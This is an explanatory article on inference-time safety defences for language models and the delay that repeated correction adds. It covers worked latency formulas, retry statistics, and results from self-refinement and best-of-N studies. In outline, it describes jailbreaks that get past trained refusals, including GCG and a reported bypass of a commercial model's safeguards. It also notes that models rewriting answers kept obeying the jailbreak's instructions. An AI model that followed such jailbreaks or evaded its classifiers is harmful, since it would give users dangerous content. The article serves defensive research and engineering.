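# Inference-time safety alignment of language models and the delay caused by correcting output repeatedly

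## What is inference-time safety alignment?

Inference-time safety alignment makes a language model's answers safer while the model runs, without changing its weights, the billions of numbers that developers set during training and that determine its behaviour. A language model is a neural network that continues text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Inference is the stage after training, when the network answers requests. An inference-time defence may add a warning to the prompt, adjust the network's internal signals, change the probabilities of possible next words, or discard a draft and have the model write another. Some of these interventions delay the answer because the model generates text that the user never sees.

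### How a language model writes

A model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces them one at a time. For every new token the network runs once over the text so far. This run, a forward pass, gives each token in the vocabulary a score, its logit. A function named softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / β) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / β)

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i, and β is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. If there were only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 67, 24 and 9 percent at temperature 1, and about 87, 12 and 2 percent at temperature 0.5.

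The system then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, so the same prompt always gets the same answer. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, usually from a shortlist of the most likely tokens. With sampling, a model may refuse a request on one try and comply on the next, so an attacker can benefit from asking again. A defence can also use this variation by discarding a bad answer and drawing another.

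*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), a textbook, splits the work of answering into two stages. In the first, prefill, the network processes all the prompt's tokens in parallel, which is possible because they are available from the start. For each token, it stores intermediate results, the keys and values used to process later tokens, in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to reprocess all the earlier text at every step. The cache takes up a lot of memory. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) puts it at roughly 320 KiB per token for a typical model with 70 billion parameters, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128,000 tokens.

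Prefill also produces the first token of the answer. Decoding, the second stage, produces the rest. At each step, the model processes the latest token, reads the cache, adds one entry to it and produces one new token, until it produces a special token that marks the end. These steps must run one after another because each token depends on the one before. Computing power usually limits prefill, whereas decoding rereads the weights and the cache from memory at every step and does little computation with them (*Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage*, 2026).

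*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems* (Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues, 2025) tabulates requests to Microsoft's Azure cloud service in 2024. In conversations, the median prompt had 928 tokens and the median answer had 41. An exchange of that size takes one prefill and about 40 decoding steps.

### What safety training does, and why developers add to it

A language model trained only to continue text will continue a harmful request much as it would any other. Developers therefore train it further, on examples of safe answers and on people's preferences between answers. *Safety Context Injection* (Xu, Chang et al., 2026) describes the aim as raising the probability that the model refuses unsafe requests. This training does not guarantee refusal, and models remain vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce what it was trained to refuse. A November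 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* found that skilled attackers given ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time, although training methods had improved over the year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* described progress on worst-case robustness as slow, even though developers now train almost every leading model to resist attacks.

One argument for acting at run time is speed. Xu and colleagues note that safety training is expensive to repeat and may not keep pace with new jailbreaks. A separate component is quicker to replace, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) illustrates. Anthropic released the model Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later the US government put export controls on it, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around its safeguards. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor because weaker models could find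 the same software flaws. By 30 June it had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. The classifier blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, but it also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

Further training, called fine-tuning, can also weaken the refusals a model learned in safety training, even when the new text is entirely harmless. Hospitals, law firms and banks often want models fine-tuned on text from their own fields. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied medical, legal and financial versions of two older chat models. Simple tests can miss the weakness. The medical version of Llama 2, a 2023 model, refused every plainly worded harmful request, but GCG, an automated search for jailbreaks, succeeded against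 it 31 percent of the time.

Models that take audio input can lose far more. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), harmless training data raised jailbreak success from single digits to as much as 87 percent. That figure is a worst case, because the researchers chose the recordings most likely to do damage. The choice of examples matters in text models too. According to *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), earlier work found that harmless examples degrade safety when their representations inside the network resemble those of harmful ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), a comparison of 32 models by researchers at Huawei, warns that post-training and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output, may also degrade safety systematically.

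Many operators can align a model only at inference time. A company that rents a model through an online interface cannot change the model's weights, so it controls only the input and what it does with the output. Its obligations may also differ from those the developer had in mind. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, mentions local law and changing safety policies among the things that developers cannot fully anticipate during training.

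Chhabra and colleagues prefer to repair a model's weights where possible, rather than defend it at run time. They argue that steering a model's internal signals at run time tends to make it refuse more harmless requests, needs careful tuning for each model and adds computation to every answer.

### How researchers score a defence

Attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, so lower is safer. The rate depends on who or what grades the answers. In one test, Chhabra and colleagues counted an attack as successful whenever the answer contained no recognisable refusal. Shen, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Light Alignment Improves LLM Safety via Model Self-Reflection with a Single Neuron*, had another language model rate each answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5. A rambling, useless reply counts as a success under the refusal test but could easily be rated harmless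 by the model, so attack success rates from different papers are often not comparable.

A system that refused every request would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, so researchers also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, using questions that sound dangerous but aren't. They measure the delay as slowdown, which is the time an answer takes with the defence divided by the time it takes without it.

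### Where the defences act

*Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* sorts these methods into controls around a model, changes inside it, and systems of several cooperating models. Shen and colleagues sort them by strategy: outside intervention, search for a safe wording, or reliance on the model's own judgement. For studying delay, it is more useful to sort them by when they intervene in the answering process, because that determines how much finished work they can throw away.

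A user might ask a harmless question such as "Which household cleaners should I never mix?" A good answer has to name dangerous combinations. An overly strict defence might block that answer, while a model with too few safeguards might go beyond the warning and explain how to make the mixtures.

A defence that acts on the prompt runs before the model starts to write. In Xu and colleagues' design, a guard model reads the question and either returns a refusal or places a short risk report before the question. For example, the report might describe the question as one about household safety that mentions toxic fumes. The protected model then answers with the report in its prompt.

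A defence can also edit activations, the numbers that pass between the network's layers as it processes the question. Researchers average the activations that harmful prompts produce and subtract the average for harmless prompts. The result is a direction r associated with refusal. Steering adds a multiple of r to the activation h at a chosen layer, giving h + αr. If α is too large, the model refuses to discuss cleaners at all.

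Once the network has produced probabilities for the next token, a defence can mix in those of a safety model, a second and safer model that has read the same text. A common formula is

p = p_main + α (p_safe − p_main)

Suppose the main model gives a 10 percent chance to a token that begins a warning about fumes, and the safety model gives it 60 percent. Shen and colleagues set α, the safety model's weight, to 0.1 for prompts that look low-risk and 0.9 for risky ones. The token's mixed probability is then 15 percent for a low-risk prompt and 55 percent for a risky one.

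Other defences act after the model has written part of the answer. One kind checks the text periodically and, if it has become harmful, deletes the last stretch and resumes from an earlier point. Another generates several candidate continuations and keeps the one that scores highest on a reward model, which is a model that scores text, here mostly for safety.

The remaining defences act on a finished answer. The system can give the model its own draft about cleaners and ask for a safer version. It can generate N full answers and return the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. Or it can pass the answer to a classifier that allows or blocks it.

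| Where it acts | Defence | Extra work | Discards written text? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Guard model or added safety note | One more reading of the request, and a longer prompt | No |
| Activations | Steering | A small addition at the edited layers | No |
| Token probabilities | Mixing in a safety model | A second network's forward pass for each token it guides | No |
| Partial answer | Rewinding | Regular checks, then new text for the deleted stretch | When a check fails |
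| Partial answer | Reward-guided search | Several candidates, each with a score | At every choice |
| Finished answer | Rewriting | Reading the draft and writing a new version | Whenever it rewrites |
| Finished answer | Best-of-N | N answers and N scores | All but one answer |
| Finished answer | Output classifier | One reading of the answer | When it blocks |

The methods that repeat work would do different amounts of extra work on the question about cleaners. Best-of-N with N set to 4 writes four answers, even if the question is harmless. Rewinding adds only the checks, unless one of them raises a false alarm. So in methods that correct only when something looks wrong, the mistakes that cause needless refusals can also make users wait.

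Commercial systems combine several of these layers. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it added separate classifiers that redirect flagged requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company reported that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions and that some of the flagged requests were harmless.

### A frozen model with a defence, and a retrained one

Retraining changes a model's weights, so the new behaviour is present wherever those weights are used. A defence around a frozen model changes only the system it is built into, and the operator can adjust or remove it. Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, are the same underlying model, sold as separate products because Mythos 5 runs with some of the safeguards lifted. This arrangement depends on the company keeping the weights private. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without the defence, which is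 one reason the *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies fundamental limits to safeguarding such models. *Inference-Time Control for Trustworthy Large Language Models* describes retraining and run-time control as complementary and argues that the latter cannot replace a well-trained model.

Editing a model's weights can have the same effect as steering its activations at inference time. Chhabra and colleagues take the refusal direction of the original chat model and write it into the weights of the fine-tuned one, with no further training. They prove that the edited model behaves exactly as if its activations were being steered, with a strength that depends on how closely the input resembles harmful ones, so it needs no separate steering step at run time. With a simpler edit that doesn't depend on this resemblance, the GCG attack's success rate against the medical model fell from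 31 to 4 percent, but another attack's rose slightly, from 1.4 to 2.8 percent.

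## Why does repeated correction slow generation?

Correction slows an answer mainly by making the model produce more tokens one after another. Microsoft's *Performance and latency*, part of the documentation for its Azure OpenAI service, gives the time for a complete answer as

total time = time to first token + time between tokens × tokens generated

The time to first token includes prefill, which processes the prompt, and any time spent in a queue. A prompt token adds little time compared with a generated one, so for most answers, generation takes much longer than the wait for the first token. The examples below use an answer of 200 tokens at 20 milliseconds (ms) a token, which takes 4 seconds. They leave out prefill unless stated otherwise.

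### Why a discarded token costs as much as a kept one

Because every decoding step rereads the weights, the memory's bandwidth, which is the amount of data it can deliver per second, sets a minimum:

time per token ≥ size of the weights / memory bandwidth

*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the same rule as an upper limit on speed. The rule leaves out reads of the KV cache and other overheads, so real steps take longer. In *Human-Less LLM Serving*, Lian, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply it to a model with 7 billion parameters, whose weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. An A100, a common data-centre chip, reads 2,039 gigabytes a second, so reading the weights takes about 7 ms for every token. The arithmetic alone would take about 0.05 ms. In a 20 ms step, the same chip could read about 40 gigabytes, the weights of a model with about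 20 billion parameters.

A draft that the system deletes requires as many reads of the weights as a displayed draft of the same length. Faster hardware shortens the wait in seconds but doesn't reduce the slowdown relative to the undefended model, because it speeds up both. Compressing the weights from 16 bits to 4 has the same effect, raising the maximum speed of both fourfold.

### Five sources of delay

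Defences lose time in five ways, and many combine several of them.

| Source of delay | Example | Total time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discarded tokens | The system deletes the draft and writes another of the same length | 8 s | 2× |
| Critique tokens | The model writes a 100-token critique, then keeps its draft | 6 s | 1.5× |
| Scoring passes | A reward model scores ten candidates for every token, one after another, at 5 ms each | 14 s | 3.5× |
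| Second model | An equally large safety model runs after the main one at every step | 8 s | 2× |
| Withheld output | The user sees nothing until the answer is complete | 4 s | 1× |

A defence that critiques and rewrites a draft slows generation because the model must generate the discarded draft and the critique as well as the final answer. For example, at 50 tokens per second, a 200-token draft, a 100-token critique and a 200-token rewrite take 10 seconds, 2.5 times as long as the 4 seconds needed for the draft alone. The model also has to read the draft and the critique, but this adds little delay because it can process existing text in parallel.

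The costs can be put into one formula:

total time = (K + D + C) × (t + e)

K, D and C are the numbers of kept, discarded and critique tokens, t is the normal time per token, and e is the extra time per token for scoring or for a second model. Because the two brackets are multiplied, combining defences can add a long delay. If the rewriting defence also ran an equally large safety model at every step, it would produce 500 tokens at 40 ms each, taking 20 seconds, or five times the normal time.

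The extra time e depends on how large the added model is and how often it runs. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024) measured a 1.9× slowdown for ARGS, an early method of reward-guided search, with ten candidates per token on a small model from 2022. They noted that scoring the candidates in parallel would reduce the slowdown. In the example, if scoring all ten candidates together took 5 ms, each token would need 25 ms instead of 70, and the slowdown would fall from 3.5× to 1.25×.

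A small second model can add little delay, though more than its size suggests. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that mixes two models' probabilities to guard against copying protected books, much as some jailbreak defences do to guard against harmful output. Running a 1.8-billion-parameter model beside a 70-billion-parameter one slowed generation by a factor of 1.1, compared with 2.0 for an alternative that ran the large model twice per token. The small model added only 2.6 percent more arithmetic, and He and colleagues attribute the rest of the delay to memory traffic and synchronising the two models. Another method slowed generation by a factor of 1.3 with the same pair, so the delay also depends on how a method combines the probabilities.

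A defence adds little delay if it limits its extra work to the start of the answer. If it doubles the time for only the first two tokens of a 200-token answer, from 20 ms to 40 ms each, the whole answer takes 4.04 seconds instead of 4, or 1.01× as long. This small delay is the appeal of methods such as SafeDecoding, which concentrate on the opening tokens.

### Averages hide the users who wait

Many defences correct only the answers that look unsafe. Suppose the rewriting defence is triggered by 5 percent of requests, and that deciding whether to trigger it costs nothing. The mean time is then

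0.95 × 4 s + 0.05 × 10 s = 4.3 s

The mean slowdown is 1.075×, but one user in twenty waits 2.5 times as long as before. In general, if a share q of requests is slowed by a factor of s and the rest are unaffected, the mean slowdown is 1 + q(s − 1). The mean can therefore be small either because corrections add little delay or because few requests need them.

The check that triggers a correction can also add delay. If the model has to write the 100-token critique to find out whether its draft is safe, every request takes longer. Then 95 percent of answers take 6 seconds and 5 percent take 10, and the mean slowdown is 1.55×. Most of that delay affects people whose answers needed no correction.

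### How many drafts a retry needs

Some defences simply discard an unsafe draft and sample another. Suppose each draft is safe with probability p, independently of the others, and the system stops at the first safe one. It always writes one draft. With probability 1 − p that draft fails and the system is back where it started, so the expected number of drafts E satisfies

E = 1 + (1 − p)E, and therefore E = 1/p

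A practical system needs a limit, since an unlucky run could otherwise go on indefinitely. With a cap of R drafts, the system writes draft k + 1 only if the first k have all failed, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. Adding these probabilities from k = 0 to R − 1 gives the expected number under the cap:

E_R = (1 − (1 − p)^R) / p

The mean is again a poor guide to the longest waits. At p = 0.5, the mean is two drafts, or 8 seconds, and half of all users get their answer from the first draft. The chance of finding a safe draft is 93.8 percent within four drafts and 96.9 percent within five, so the 95th percentile is five drafts, or 20 seconds.

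| Chance that a draft is safe | Mean drafts, no cap | 95th percentile, no cap | Mean drafts, cap of 5 | No safe draft in 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 1.1 | 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 5 | 1.9 | 3.1% |
| 0.2 | 5 | 14 | 3.4 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 29 | 4.1 | 59% |

A cap on retries replaces very long waits with failures, so the designer has to decide what the user gets when the cap is reached. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses a capped retry loop for reasoning that stops and reports failure. A chatbot could refuse in that case. *SafeSpec* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defence that also limits its retries, but it keeps the candidate with the highest safety score.

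SafeSpec tries to raise p as well. It deletes the segment that looked unsafe and inserts a reminder to check for harm before the model tries again. SafeSpec argues that a model that has already begun a harmful passage is unlikely to continue safely, and has a better chance if it resumes from an earlier point. RAIN, a method from 2023, also rewinds. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.5 would cut the mean number of attempts from five to two. Each attempt also takes less time if it replaces a sentence instead of a whole answer.

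Checking an answer in more steps creates more places where retries can run out, but the limit on attempts per step needs to rise only slowly. Suppose half of all attempts fail at each step, and the checker makes no mistakes. A limit of ten attempts per step keeps the total risk of running out below 1 percent over ten steps, and a limit of fourteen does so over a hundred. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* proves that, in general, a sufficient limit grows with the logarithm of the number of steps.

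Real checkers make mistakes, so the number of drafts depends on how often the checker accepts one, whether or not it is safe. If a checker wrongly rejects 10 percent of the drafts for a harmless question, the system writes 1.11 drafts on average even though every draft was safe. Accepting unsafe drafts shortens the wait but lets harm through. With a strong jailbreak (p = 0.1) and a checker that misses 10 percent of unsafe drafts, each attempt has a 10 percent chance of yielding a safe answer and a 9 percent chance of yielding an unsafe one that the checker accepts. If the system retries until the checker accepts a draft, 47 percent of the answers it returns are unsafe.

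The 1/p formula also assumes that attempts are independent. *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (2025) warns that this assumption can fail, for example when a chatbot's regenerated answer depends on its earlier ones. Under greedy decoding, retrying from the same prompt cannot help because it produces the same draft.

The probability p that a draft passes the safety check varies by prompt, and using its average across prompts underestimates the delay. If p is 0.9 for half the prompts and 0.1 for the other half, the average p is 0.5, which would mean two drafts per prompt. The true mean is about 5.6, because the difficult prompts need ten drafts each on average.

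### Why judging finished answers prevents streaming

Chatbots usually stream their output, displaying each token as soon as the model produces it. Streaming lets the user start reading early but doesn't change the total time. Lian and colleagues say the first token should usually appear within 0.5 to 2 seconds for chat and in under 0.2 seconds for coding assistants and voice. After that, 50 to 100 ms per token is fast enough for fluent reading.

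Suppose prefill takes half a second. Without a defence, the user sees the first token after 0.5 seconds and the last after 4.5. If a defence has to judge the finished answer before releasing it, the user waits 4.5 seconds plus the time for the check before seeing the first token, although the total time hardly changes. With the critique and rewrite, the first token appears after 6.5 seconds if the system streams the rewrite unchecked, and after 10.5 seconds if it checks the rewrite too.

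The alternative is to show users text before checking it. According to *From Judgment to Interference* (2025), a detector that needs the complete output must either delay the service or let users see harmful text before the system withdraws it. Commercial tools offer the same choice. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking*, the documentation for its Guardrails software, describes a default mode that finishes all checks before showing any output and a streaming mode that is faster but less safe. Amazon Web Services' *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes one mode that holds back each chunk of text until it has been scanned, and an asynchronous mode that adds no delay but may show inappropriate text until the scan catches up.

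Checking an answer in small pieces avoids most of the wait if the checks run while the model keeps writing. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang et al., 2026) compared three schedules in a simulation, using answers of 160 tokens on average, split into 16 chunks, and a checker that takes 36 ms per call. One check at the end added 36 ms, but gave no result until the answer was complete. Pausing the model for a check after every chunk added 576 ms. Checking each chunk while the model wrote the next one added only 36 ms at speeds of up to 160 tokens a second, because all the checks except the last ran during generation. At 320 tokens a second, the model wrote chunks faster than the checker could process them, and the delay rose to about 103 ms.

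In the running example, a ten-token chunk takes 200 ms to write. With overlapping checks, the first chunk would therefore appear 236 ms after prefill instead of 4 seconds. But the system cannot rewrite what the user has already read without the user noticing. Once it has released a sentence, it can only stop or continue from there. A defence that rewinds further has to hold back more text.

Streaming matters less when no person is reading. An agent, a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, usually waits for the full response before acting, so withholding the output adds no delay. Rare corrections are a bigger problem for agents because they make many calls in a row. If each call has a 5 percent chance of triggering a rewrite, a task with 20 calls has a 64 percent chance of at least one.

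### What can run in parallel

A server can process several answers together as a batch, producing tokens for all of them in the same decoding step. The answers share one read of the weights, as *ShuntServe* (2026) explains, so a decoding step takes only slightly longer with a larger batch. *Sangam* (2026) found that the step time of two ordinary models with 7 and 8 billion parameters rose only slowly up to a batch of 64. Prefill time, however, grows in proportion to the batch size.

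This means that generating independent candidates in parallel adds little delay. In *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a 32-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and found that going from 1 to 16 parallel attempts added almost no delay, while 64 added a little because of the larger KV cache. With best-of-N, four candidates of 200 tokens take 16 seconds one after another but little more than 4 seconds together, plus scoring time. If their lengths differ, the system has to wait for the longest.

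Retries can also run in parallel. With p = 0.5, a system that writes five drafts at once has a 96.9 percent chance of producing at least one safe draft in about 4 seconds, while sequential retries take 8 seconds on average. However, the parallel system writes 1,000 tokens for every request, compared with an average of 400 for the sequential one.

Batching cannot shorten a chain of steps in which each depends on the one before. The model has to write a draft before it can criticise it, and finish the critique before it can rewrite the draft in response. Token-by-token search has the same problem on a smaller scale, because the system can score ten candidate tokens together but has to choose one before it can generate candidates for the next position. In *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish best-of-N, whose delay grows only modestly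 with N, from beam search, which scores partial answers and must synchronise them at every step. They therefore account for token use and elapsed time separately.

Speculative decoding is one way to produce several tokens of the same answer per step. A small model drafts a few tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single forward pass. Wang and colleagues measured speedups of up to 1.64× with it. Xu, Zhang and colleagues point out in *SafeSpec* that some defences interfere with this process. If an operator had to switch off a 1.64× speedup to install a defence, generation would become 1.64× slower, even before counting the delay added by the defence itself.

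### Why parallel candidates still cost capacity

Latency is the time one user waits, while throughput is the amount of work a server completes per second. Parallel candidates add little latency on a quiet server because they use arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle. Lian and colleagues cite utilisation of 5 to 10 percent for a single request, against 80 to 90 percent for a batch of 64 on a 7-billion-parameter model. But a busy server already fills those units with other users' requests, so extra candidates reduce throughput. If each answer is 200 tokens long, a server that produces 5,000 tokens per second can finish 25 answers per second, but only about six with best-of-4.

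Memory can run out before computing power does. Each candidate needs KV cache entries for its own text, so this part of the cache grows in proportion to the candidates' number and length, as *Sampling-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025) notes. The candidates can share the entries for the prompt. When memory is full, the server can't enlarge the batch, and new requests have to queue. *Apt-Serve* (2025) tested a serving system that was at this limit more than 80 percent of the time with only three requests arriving per second, and about 70 percent of requests met their latency targets.

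Other users' responses also slow down, even without a queue. Gandhi, Hari and colleagues (2026), in *Pacing Branch Parallelism in LLM Serving*, studied requests that split one answer into branches, which the model writes in parallel. Best-of-N candidates put a similar load on the server. Each branch slightly lengthens the decoding step that the whole batch shares. A request with five branches gets five tokens from the longer step, but an unbranched request still gets one. At peak load, admitting every branch lengthened steps by more than 150 ms, when the target was 50 ms per token.

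Gandhi and colleagues address this by admitting extra branches only when every request in the batch can still meet its deadline. On a 32-billion-parameter model, their server delivered 1.77 times as much output on time as one without parallel branches, and 1.48 times as much as one that always admitted them. A safety system could schedule candidates the same way, generating more when the server is less busy. But if it needs all N candidates before it can choose an answer, postponing some makes the user who sent the request wait longer.

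## What does rewriting a finished answer cost?

In the earlier example, one round of critique and rewriting made an answer take 2.5 times as long. The average delay also depends on how many answers a defence rewrites and how many rounds each one needs. In published tests, the first round usually brings most of the improvement.

### The self-refinement loop

Kim, Yuk and Cho (2024), in *Break the Breakout*, adapted self-refinement, a technique for improving answers in coding and mathematics, as a defence against jailbreaks. The protected model needs no further training. A separate cost model, which gives harmful text a positive score and safe text a negative one, controls the loop:

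1. The model answers the request as usual.
2. The cost model scores the draft. If the score is zero or below, the user gets the draft.
3. Otherwise, the model writes a critique of the harmful content in the draft.
4. The model reads the request, the draft and the critique, and writes a new answer.
5. The new answer returns to step 2. If the loop reaches its limit, the user gets the last rewrite, safe or not.

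Models with little safety training often found nothing wrong with a harmful draft, because it did what the user had asked. The critique prompt therefore states that the draft contains harm, and the system supplies the critique's opening words, "The problem with this response is that". The rewriting prompt instructs the model to refuse, explain the risks and offer a harmless alternative.

Kim and colleagues tested the loop on three chat models from 2023, each with about 7 billion parameters. They sampled several answers to each of 619 jailbreak prompts, which gave 2,623 answers per model. They cut every answer off at 128 tokens. The table shows attack success rates for Starling and Zephyr, the two models with little safety training. The JSON columns are for an improved version of the loop.

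| Rounds allowed | Starling | Starling, JSON | Zephyr | Zephyr, JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (draft only) | 74.1% | 74.1% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| 1 | 2.0% | 0.5% | 5.3% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 1.4% | 0.1% |

The third model, Llama 2, had been through safety training. Its attack success rate started at 11.9 percent and fell to zero after one round of rewriting. Adding a safety reminder to the prompt takes much less computation, but it still left attack success at 48.8 percent on Starling and 64.4 percent on Zephyr.

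### Why later rounds achieve less

The first round repaired 93 percent of Zephyr's harmful drafts. The second repaired fewer than half of the answers that reached it, which lowered attack success to 2.9 percent. If it had worked as well as the first, attack success would have dropped to about 0.4 percent. The fourth round repaired about a tenth of the answers that reached it. The loop releases each answer as soon as it passes, so later rounds work only on answers that earlier rounds failed to repair.

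The differences between late rounds also come from very few answers. After ten rounds, about 37 of Zephyr's 2,623 answers and about 11 of Starling's were still harmful.

Kim and colleagues found that most failures arose in the rewriting step. The critique was often correct, but the model had to reread the original request to rewrite the answer, and it kept following the jailbreak's instructions. To prevent this, they wrapped the request and the draft in JSON, a format for labelled data, so that the model would treat both as material to work on. One round with JSON reduced attack success on Zephyr as much as five rounds without it did. Formatting the text as Python code worked almost as well.

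### How long the loop takes

Kim and colleagues report no timings, but their results show how often the loop runs, since every answer that is still harmful goes into another round. If a critique is as long as an answer, each round adds twice the time of the original draft. With a limit of one round, responding to an attack would then take Zephyr on average 2.6 times as long as it would without the defence. With a limit of ten, it would take only 3.0 times as long, because so few answers need the later rounds.

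By the same calculation, JSON wrapping reduces the average response time with a ten-round limit from 3.0 to 2.7 times the drafting time. It helps the slowest answers most. An answer that uses all ten rounds takes 21 times as long as its draft, and wrapping reduces the share that still fail after the tenth round from 1.4 to 0.1 percent. A designer could also lower the limit to two rounds, which with JSON wrapping leaves attack success at 0.5 percent and keeps the longest wait to five times the drafting time.

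Those averages are for attacks. Most requests to a real service are harmless, and they enter the loop only when the cost model raises a false alarm. If it wrongly flagged 4 percent of harmless answers, and one round of rewriting was enough each time, the mean slowdown would be 1.08×, plus the time the cost model takes to evaluate every answer. The actual false-alarm rate is unknown because the test contained no ordinary requests. Kim and colleagues noticed that the cost model misclassified some safe answers when its input also included the jailbreak prompt, so they gave it only the answer.

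### The same model controls the loop and grades it

The same cost model determines when rewriting stops and whether an attack counts as successful. If it scores a harmful answer as safe, rewriting stops and the answer counts as a success for the defence. The reported attack success rate can therefore fall either because rewriting makes answers safer or because it produces harmful answers that the cost model scores as safe.

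The cost model correctly classified 95.6 percent of a standard set of questions and answers. Its 4.4 percent error rate is more than twice the 2.0 percent attack success rate reported for Starling after one round, so Starling's true attack success rate could be higher. Finding out by how much would require a second, independent judge.

Kim and colleagues also counted answers that contained no stock refusal phrase. On Starling, that share fell only from 80.1 to 54.6 percent after one round. They rightly consider this measure crude, because a safe answer need not contain any of the listed phrases. But the rewriting prompt asks for an answer that opens with a refusal, so it is odd that more than half had none. The fall from 74.1 percent is so large that the defence almost certainly helps, but the differences between 0.5 and 0.2 percent are much less reliable.

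The rewritten answers kept more of their usefulness than answers from defences that need less computation. On a reward model for helpfulness, Starling's safe answers scored 4.5 without a defence, 4.2 with one round of self-refinement and 2.4 with the safety reminder. Zephyr's score rose slightly with self-refinement, from 5.0 to 5.4. Three human judges also compared some of the answers, but they agreed so little that Kim and colleagues set their verdicts aside.

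### Comparing several drafts before revising

*Test-Time Preference Optimization* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2025) combines rewriting with best-of-N. The protected model writes five answers, and a reward model scores them. The protected model then compares the best answer with the worst, explains why the best one is better, turns that explanation into instructions, and uses them to write five new answers. After two rounds of rewriting, it has written 15 answers, and the system returns the one with the highest score.

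The model can generate the five answers in parallel, but it must complete the steps of each round in order. If the comparison and the instructions take 100 tokens each, and an answer takes 200, the initial answer and two rounds of rewriting require 1,000 tokens in sequence. At 20 ms per token, that takes 20 seconds, five times as long as a single answer, not counting scoring. The server generates 3,400 tokens in total, 17 times as many as for a single answer.

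Li and colleagues estimate that the run-time method uses about 9.3 quadrillion arithmetic operations per request for a 70-billion-parameter model. Training the same model on preferences from the same reward model took about 72,840 quadrillion. Training happens once, while the run-time method adds computation to every request, so the large saving they describe holds only for a small number of requests. After about 7,800, the run-time method has used more computing power than the training did, and a popular chatbot would reach that number very quickly.

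The safety gains were modest on models that already had safety training. Li and colleagues used two tests, neither of which includes jailbreaks. On XSTest, which checks whether a model answers harmless requests and refuses harmful ones, accuracy rose from 88.7 to 89.6 percent for Llama 3.1 70B and from 87.1 to 90.7 percent for the smaller Mistral Small, both 2024 models. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful questions, Llama's average reward rose from −6.4 to −3.6. XSTest is the better evidence because a separate classifier judged the answers, whereas the BeaverTails scores came from the same reward model that guided the rewriting.

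The first round again brought the largest gain, so Li and colleagues stopped at two for their main tests. They also tried five rounds of 20 answers on a version of Llama without preference training. This required generating 120 answers per request, and XSTest accuracy was 89.6 percent, slightly below the 90.4 percent from two rounds of five answers.

An operator can use fewer rounds by generating more answers in parallel. Two rounds of 15 answers reached about the same reward as four rounds of five. Halving the rounds shortens the user's wait, but the model writes 45 answers instead of 25, so this option suits a server with spare capacity better than a busy one.

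The method also depends on the model's ability to use criticism. With Llama 3.1 8B, the reward fell from round to round. A small model may therefore spend several times as long on an answer and make it worse.

### Rewriting from a random point

Faria and Smith (2025), in *Sample, Don't Search*, propose QAlign, which revises an answer without writing a critique. The model starts with a complete answer. At each step the system picks a random position, keeps the text before it and has the model write the rest again. A reward model scores the new version, and the system accepts it with probability

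min(1, exp((r_new − r_old) / β) × L_old / L_new)

Here r is the reward, L is the length in tokens, and β sets how much the reward matters. If the lengths are equal, the system always accepts an improvement, and with β at 0.5 it accepts a version that scores 0.5 points lower 37 percent of the time. If it rejects the new version, it keeps the old one and tries again from another random position.

QAlign accepts some worse answers by design, because a reward model makes mistakes and a search that only maximises its score will eventually find answers that exploit them. QAlign instead samples from a fixed target distribution, which gives more weight to answers that have high rewards and that the original model is likely to produce. With more steps, the samples come closer to that distribution. QAlign then chooses among them by majority vote or, for open-ended questions, picks the answer most similar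 to the others.

Each step keeps half of the answer on average, along with its entries in the KV cache. Producing T versions of an answer of N tokens therefore takes about

(T + 1) × N / 2 tokens

compared with T × N for independent answers. Faria and Smith used 1,024 versions in their broadest comparison. For 200-token answers, that comes to 102,500 tokens instead of 204,800.

QAlign is at a disadvantage on delay because it has to finish one version before it can revise it. At 20 ms a token, generating 102,500 tokens in sequence takes 34 minutes, and parallel hardware can't remove this disadvantage. Faria and Smith acknowledge it, and they report computing power instead of time. A user could stop the process much earlier, but the approximation to the target would be poorer.

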